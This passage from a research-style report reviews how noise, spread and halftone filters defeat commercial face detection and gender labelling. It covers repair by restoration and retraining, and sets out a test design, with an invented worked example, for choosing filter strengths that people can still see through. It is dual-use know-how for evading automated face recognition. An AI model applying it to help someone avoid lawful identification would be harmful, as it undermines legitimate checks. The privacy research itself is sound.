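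A notch filter loses less detail. It splits the picture into repeating patterns and removes only those at the spacing and angle of the dots. It works best on a regular grid like the one in *Two-Face*, where all the inks share one angle. A colour print needs several notches, and each also removes any facial detail with the same spacing. Applying these methods to every picture would damage the clean ones for no benefit, so a service would first have to detect which pictures contain dots.

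Kang and colleagues tried to repair other kinds of damage by running the LFW pictures through three restoration programs, GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR, which reconstruct a degraded face using patterns learned from many other faces. GFPGAN raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by an average of 8.9 points across the 19 models. SphereFace, the weakest model, gained the most, at 23.8 points, while AdaFace lost 0.5.

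All three programs reduced accuracy on some other kinds of damage. On pictures with altered contrast, GFPGAN lowered it by 1.6 points and DiffBIR by 10.5. DiffBIR also lowered it by 7.6 points on defocused pictures, and its average gain over all 20 kinds of damage was close to zero. Kang and colleagues suggest that the programs distort facial landmarks that a good matcher can still use, so a restored face may look cleaner but resemble the person less.

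The size of these gains is uncertain, because adding CodeFormer's gain under salt-and-pepper noise to the published average for a model called Softmax-IR would give an accuracy of 102 per cent. The comparison must have used a different baseline, perhaps the accuracy at a single severity level. The signs of the changes are more reliable than any accuracy calculated from them.

Cleaning noisy pictures might help Google's service, as Hosseini and colleagues proposed, but their filters were designed for specific kinds of noise and involved less guesswork than a program that reconstructs a face.

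### Training on filtered pictures

Retraining changes the model instead of the picture. Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) retrained DeepFace on unfiltered portraits of cricketers and, separately, on portraits treated with one filter at a time, again using as few as 16 pictures. They then tested every version on 480 other portraits under all the filters, which shows whether training on one filter helps against another.

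The test set has twice as many men as women, so the table gives the plain average of the accuracies for men and women from the Global North and South. Each row is a training set and each column a test condition.

| Trained on | No filter | RGB 0.3 | RGB 0.5 | Greyscale | Spread | Painted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 75% | 67% | 55% | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Unfiltered | 92% | 86% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 86% |
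| RGB 0.3 | 92% | 87% | 79% | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| RGB 0.5 | 89% | 86% | 83% | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| Greyscale | 92% | 86% | 72% | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Spread | 92% | 86% | 73% | 93% | 90% | 86% |
| Painted mask | 88% | 80% | 67% | 89% | 84% | 87% |
| Mixture | 91% | 88% | 75% | 93% | 91% | 86% |

Training on pictures with any one filter improved the score on pictures with every other filter, but most of the gain had little to do with filters. Training on sixteen unfiltered portraits raised the score on spread pictures from 70 to 91 per cent, and using sixteen spread portraits instead did no better. A balanced training set of any kind corrected much of DeepFace's tendency to label faces "man".

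Heavy noise is the exception. On pictures with RGB noise at 0.5, training on unfiltered portraits gave 73 per cent, training with noise at 0.3 gave 79, and training with noise at 0.5 gave 83. Training with spread or greyscale did not improve results on these pictures. Apparently a model has to be trained on noisy pictures to handle strong noise, and training with mild noise gives part of the improvement.

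This protection came with a drop in accuracy on unfiltered pictures, which the averages only partly show. The version trained at a noise setting of 0.5 labelled 65 per cent of women from the Global South correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the version trained on unfiltered portraits. Men from the Global North did better with the noisy training, at 96 per cent instead of 86. Using 32 noisy portraits instead of 16 made the drop smaller, and the average rose to 87 per cent at a noise setting of 0.5 and to 91 per cent without a filter.

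The differences of one or two points in the table mean little, because the test set contains only 80 women from each region. Jaiswal and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, but this does not remove the uncertainty from having so few people.

They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to bring some pictures closer together in its features and push others apart. For each portrait, they used a copy with RGB noise at 0.3 as the picture to bring closer, and an unfiltered portrait of someone of the opposite gender as the one to push away. The training minimised

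0.8 × triplet loss + 0.2 × classification loss,

where the triplet loss penalises the model if the noisy copy is not sufficiently closer than the other person's portrait, and the classification loss penalises wrong gender labels.

With contrastive learning, the four-group average fell only slightly as noise increased, even beyond the training strength, from 85 per cent without a filter to 84 at a noise setting of 0.3 and 82 at 0.5. But simple retraining on portraits at 0.3 scored higher in every condition except the strongest noise. Contrastive learning reached only 77 per cent on greyscale pictures and 72 on masked ones, little better than the original program. Accuracy on unfiltered pictures of men from the Global North fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent.

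Training against optimised attacks is not a substitute for training on noise. Kang and colleagues tested face-matching models trained on adversarial examples. One scored 91 per cent on clean LFW pictures and 71 per cent under Gaussian noise. A conventionally trained model with the same type of loss did better on both, scoring 99.5 and 82 per cent.

The DeepFace experiments did not include newsprint, so they cannot show whether noise training would help with halftone dots. The weak transfer from spread to heavy noise gives little reason to expect that it would. The experiments also concern gender, and learning to separate men from women does not teach a model to distinguish one woman from another. Retraining a matcher in the same way would require several photographs of each person, and the cricketers' collection has only one of each.

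## How to choose a strength that people can see through

Jaiswal and colleagues, Wilber and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues all say that people could still make out their filtered pictures, but none of them reports a test with viewers. Testing that claim takes two measurements on the same pictures: people's accuracy at each filter strength s, written H(s), and the service's accuracy, written M(s). A strength is usable if

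H(0) − H(s) ≤ δ and M(s) ≤ τ,

where δ is the largest loss the tester will accept among people, and τ is the highest accuracy the service may keep. People's accuracy sets the upper end of the range and the service's accuracy sets the lower end. If the service still works at the strength where people begin to fail, there is no usable range.

### The task that people have to do

The upper end depends on what viewers have to do with the picture.

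| Task | Question for the viewer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a face | Is there a face in this picture? | 50% if half the pictures have none |
| Judging an attribute | Is this a man or a woman? | About 50% |
| Naming a familiar person | Who is this? | Close to 0% |
| Matching strangers | Do these two photos show the same person? | 50% if half the pairs match |

Viewers can probably still see a face after a filter has hidden the person's age and identity, because they need little more than dark eyes and a mouth in the right places. Judging age depends on finer detail such as wrinkles, which grain can hide or imitate. Naming someone takes enough detail to tell that person from everyone else the viewer knows. In Bachmann's experiment with block portraits, people needed about 18 blocks across the face.

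Matching strangers' faces is hard even without a filter. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022) reviews earlier experiments in which passport officers and ID card checkers made about as many errors as student volunteers. A tester therefore also has to measure human accuracy on unfiltered pairs of photos, to avoid attributing to the filter mistakes that people would have made anyway.

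### People and neural networks on the same damaged pictures

Most available comparisons between people and neural networks use pictures of objects, not faces. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the measurement needed here. Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 online participants pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. They altered the pictures in eight ways, including adding Gaussian noise, at strengths from barely visible to extreme. They then looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, and called the strengths up to that point the human-tolerated range.

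Within the range for Gaussian noise, ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was on average 0.45 percentage points less accurate than on the original images. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure because they require 95 per cent confidence that a model loses nothing, and the loss could have been as large as 1.5 points. But the estimated loss is smaller than its standard error of 0.61 points, so it is also compatible with no loss. The average covers mild as well as strong noise, so it could hide a larger drop near the limit.

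People had a clearer advantage in a larger experiment. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared networks with 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of image change. No network matched people over the full range of strengths, and the few that beat them at particular strengths did so by small margins.

The difference between people and models has since narrowed, at least for the best models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that noise and blur are no longer new to models trained on huge collections of web pictures, which already contain noisy and blurred images. They designed six stranger distortions, such as a mosaic that replaces each tile of a picture with another picture of similar colour. In a laboratory, 19 students made 11,400 judgments, choosing among 16 categories after seeing each picture for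 2.5 seconds. The best of 58 models clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions and did about as well on the other three. People still beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which redraws the picture as bent vertical lines.

The models did well even though that comparison, if anything, overstates human ability by using the best student's score at each strength. If each student saw all six distortions at all five strengths, that score rests on about 20 pictures. The luckiest of 19 people with a true accuracy of 50 per cent would score about 70 per cent on that many pictures. However, a tester deals with one particular service, which may be much less accurate than the best of 58 models.

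People and models can also be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured how far the errors of people and models coincided, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found values between 0 and 0.4. So a filter could hide some faces from a service but not from people, even if the service does as well as people on average.

Retraining could close such a gap. One large model improved from 45 to 81 per cent on the mosaic pictures after training on the six distortions. People's results should stay valid for longer. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) still uses human results from experiments published in 2018 and 2021, including about 83,000 trials from 2018. A tester who keeps the pictures and the task unchanged can reuse the viewers' results, but needs to retest the service whenever its supplier updates the model.

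### Liking a picture is different from recognising its subject

In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) made filters that look like Instagram effects and disrupt face matching. They tested four of these filters on 630 online participants, in two rounds of 315. Each participant saw one photo beside its original and filled in a questionnaire on how acceptable the change was. Other participants rated unaltered photos or the output of Fawkes and LowKey, two older programs designed to disrupt matching with changes too faint to notice.

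The black-and-white filter, called Moon, changed the photos the most but was the most acceptable of the six alterations. LowKey changed them the least and was among the least acceptable.

These ratings measure acceptability and do not show whether viewers could recognise the person. Nobody had to find a face or identify anyone, and the original beside the filtered photo would have shown them who it was. Viewers may like a silhouette that hides the person's identity and dislike a grainy portrait that is easy to recognise. Someone designing a social media filter would need to measure both acceptability and recognisability, but an audit only needs to measure recognisability.

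The study also shows why people and matching models should be tested on the same pictures. Participants rated a version of Moon trained against a single matching model, ArcFace. ArcFace linked 0.8 per cent of these filtered photos to their originals, but two other models, VGGFace2 and Facenet, linked 99.6 and 87.4 per cent. For a second version, trained against both ArcFace and VGGFace2, the three rates were 1.1, 7.7 and 9.6 per cent. Lagogiannis and colleagues left that version out of the user study because the filters trained this way altered noses and added ghostly shapes around the face. Moon's high acceptance therefore does not apply to the version that gave the strongest protection.

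### Why pixel error is a poor guide

A tester might hope to skip the viewers and calculate the damage directly. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which Hosseini and colleagues used to judge their cleaned pictures:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the original and altered colour values. The result is in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller error. Typical values are between 20 and 40.

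Noise with a standard deviation of 50 steps has an MSE of 2,500 before any clipping or rescaling, which gives a PSNR of 14 decibels. That is well below the usual range, yet Wilber and colleagues judged that people have little trouble finding faces in such noise. Making every pixel 50 steps brighter also gives 14 decibels, if no value exceeds the maximum, and leaves a face clear.

PSNR does not show how much of a face a halftone hides. In a mid-grey area with a value of 127.5, turning a pixel black or white changes it by 127.5 steps, so the PSNR is 6 decibels whatever the size of the dots. On a face 600 pixels wide, 4-pixel cells would put 150 dots across the face and keep it readable, while 100-pixel cells would put six dots across it and leave little but blobs. The PSNR is the same because the formula ignores how the black and white pixels are arranged.

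Hu and colleagues reject mean squared error for a similar reason and use visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the visible information survives. They convert it to a scale from 0 (no visible harm) to 1 (nothing left). But the limit of what people tolerated on this scale depended on the kind of change, so no single cut-off would work for all of them. The limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.77 for contrast and only 0.48 for shifts in colour. The measure is also designed for changes that resemble fading plus random noise, so it probably suits newsprint's regular dots poorly. Calculated errors can be useful for spacing out the strengths of one filter, but not for judging whether one filter leaves a face clearer than another.

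### Building the ladder

The tester applies the filter to the same photographs at a series of increasing strengths, called a ladder here. *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (2018) uses this approach for face matching and plots a model's accuracy against the strength of the change, as psychologists do for people. It notes that a multiple-choice matching trial for people has the same form as a search for a face among enrolled ones, so the same design can test both people and models.

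The tester should scale spread distances and newsprint cells to the width of the face. Wilber and colleagues similarly scaled their leopard spots to the distance between the eyes, because their photographs varied so much in size. The RGB noise setting isn't a length, so it can't be scaled this way. The tester should either use faces of the same width or choose a separate series of noise strengths for each width.

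Results from large pictures may not hold for small ones. Hu and colleagues repeated four of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and people's accuracy dropped at a lower level of visible change in all four. For JPEG compression, this limit fell from 0.94 to 0.60. A second limit, based on whether people gave the same answer before and after the change, did not fall consistently.

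The filter strengths should range from the clean picture to the point where viewers are close to guessing. Li and colleagues chose their five strengths to cover that range. A pilot test with a few viewers can show where the endpoints are, and the strengths should be closest together where either people or the service begins to fail.

### Testing viewers and the service

Viewers need to see the same files that the service receives, at a fixed size on the screen. The Chicago portraits are too large for an ordinary display, so most viewing programs shrink them, which can average away much of the noise present in the full-size file that the service receives. If the real audience would see thumbnails, the tester should show thumbnails and report their size with the result.

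No viewer should see the same photograph twice, because recognising a clean version makes the noisy one easier to recognise. Hu and colleagues followed this rule and had five people judge each picture. The tester can rotate the strengths across viewers, so that one sees a portrait at 0.2 and another sees it at 0.4. Viewing time should match the intended use. A 200-millisecond glance suits a test of fast vision, but people looking at a photo on a web page have more time and can make out more.

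A test of whether viewers can see a face must include filtered pictures without faces, to catch viewers who always answer "yes". A test of whether viewers can name the person should end with a different, unfiltered photo of each person, so that the tester can exclude people the viewer doesn't know.

The tester should fix the acceptable loss δ in advance instead of asking only whether people's accuracy dropped significantly, because a small test can miss a real drop. If people score 95 per cent on clean pictures, a fall to 91 per cent would not be significant in a one-sided test with 100 judgments, but a fall to 93 per cent would be significant with 1,000. The usable range would thus look wider simply because fewer people took part. If the whole confidence interval for the loss must stay below δ, the measured loss has to be smaller in a small test for the filter strength to pass.

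The tester should send the service pictures at every filter strength, including the unfiltered pictures and the pictures without faces. RGB noise and spread are random, so the tester should send several copies of each portrait, each filtered with new random values. Newsprint gives the same result each time, but shifting the photo by a few pixels before filtering changes where the dots fall on the face.

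For each demographic group, the report should give the detection rate and, separately, the accuracy of labels on the detected faces, both with confidence intervals. The intervals must account for repeated judgments by the same viewer and repeated photos of the same person, for example by resampling viewers and photographed people rather than individual judgments and photos. A second set of photographs should confirm the chosen range, because a setting picked for its good results may have done well partly by chance.

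### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester wants RGB noise that hides faces from a service's detector. The test uses 420 portraits of well-known people, half of them women and half men, with faces 200 pixels wide. People's accuracy may fall by at most 5 percentage points compared with the clean pictures, and the service may find at most 15 per cent of the faces. Both limits must hold at the less favourable end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

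Seventy viewers each see 420 portraits once, 60 at each of seven filter strengths, so ten people judge each portrait at each strength. They also see 420 filtered pictures without faces. For each picture, they say whether it contains a face and, if so, whose it is.

| RGB noise | Viewers see the face | Viewers name the person | Faces the service finds | Correct gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
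| 0 | 99% | 94% | 420 | 416 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% | 416 | 412 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 93% | 382 | 374 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 92% | 202 | 192 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 85% | 38 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 71% | 8 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 52% | 0 | 0 |

At a strength of 0.5, the rate at which viewers see faces falls by 2 points (interval 1 to 3), so this setting passes. At 0.6 it falls by 9 points, which is too much. Viewers report a face in only 2 per cent of the faceless pictures at every step up to 0.5, so they are not simply answering "yes".

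The service still finds 48 per cent of the faces at 0.3. At 0.4 it finds 9 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 12, so the usable range judged by the overall rate is 0.4 to 0.5. But the 38 faces found at 0.4 belong to 14 women and 24 men. The rate for men is 11 per cent, with an interval from 8 to 16, so the tester cannot be confident that it is below 15. At 0.5 the service finds three women and five men, and both groups pass easily.

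The tester then tries 0.45 and 0.5 on 420 new portraits. At 0.45 the service finds seven women and ten men, and the upper limit of the interval for men is 8.5 per cent. Viewers' scores fall by about 2 points in each group. Both settings pass, so the tester chooses 0.45 to 0.5 as the range for seeing a face.

None of the tested strengths works if viewers need to name the person. At 0.3, viewers' naming scores fall by only 2 points, but the service still finds too many faces. At 0.4, the scores fall by 9 points. At the chosen strengths, people can see that someone is in the picture but often can't tell who it is.

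The tester also sent three copies of each portrait at 0.4, each with new noise. The service found 38, 41 and 35 faces in the three sets, and 57 different people were found in at least one set. Someone who posts three filtered copies of a portrait would therefore have a 14 per cent chance of being detected at least once, compared with 9 per cent for a single copy.

The service finds so few faces at noise 0.4 that the accuracy of its gender labels is hard to estimate. It labelled 34 of 38 faces correctly, which gives a confidence interval of 76 to 96 per cent. A tester interested in wrong labels would learn more from a weaker setting at which the service still finds most faces.

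### The settings in *Two-Face*

Jaiswal and colleagues inspected the pictures by eye. This could rule out settings that obviously ruined the small pictures, but it could not measure how much less accurately people recognised faces at the chosen settings, or whether their accuracy fell more for some groups than for others. The people who prepared the pictures also had access to the clean versions, and seeing a clean version makes a noisy face easier to recognise.

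The service half of the rule can be checked without viewers. Under the 15 per cent limit from the invented example, the only published detection result that qualifies is Amazon's with RGB noise at 0.5, where it found 20 faces in 1,600 celebrity portraits. The spread settings were too weak on every collection, regardless of what people could see. A viewing test on the celebrity portraits would show whether RGB noise at 0.5 is usable against Amazon. Weaker noise is also worth testing, because Amazon detected almost no faces at 0.5 and less noise would leave more detail for people.

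Face++ found faces in 20 per cent of the same noisy portraits and Microsoft in 43 per cent, so hiding these faces from them would take more noise. If people cannot recognise the pictures at higher settings, as Jaiswal and colleagues report, RGB noise may have no usable range against these two services at that image size, at least for tasks where people must do more than notice a face.

In the large Chicago portraits, by contrast, all three services found every face with RGB noise at 0.8, and the setting stops at 1. Stronger noise would require applying the filter twice or shrinking the portraits first, which would also leave viewers with less detail. Spread can be increased further, since the test used only about a tenth of its maximum.

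Newsprint might defeat Amazon's gender labels on these portraits, rather than its face detection, but nobody has tested how well people can judge gender in the same pictures. Testing both viewers and Amazon at several cell widths from 5 to 60 pixels would show where people start to misjudge gender and whether Amazon fails at a smaller width.
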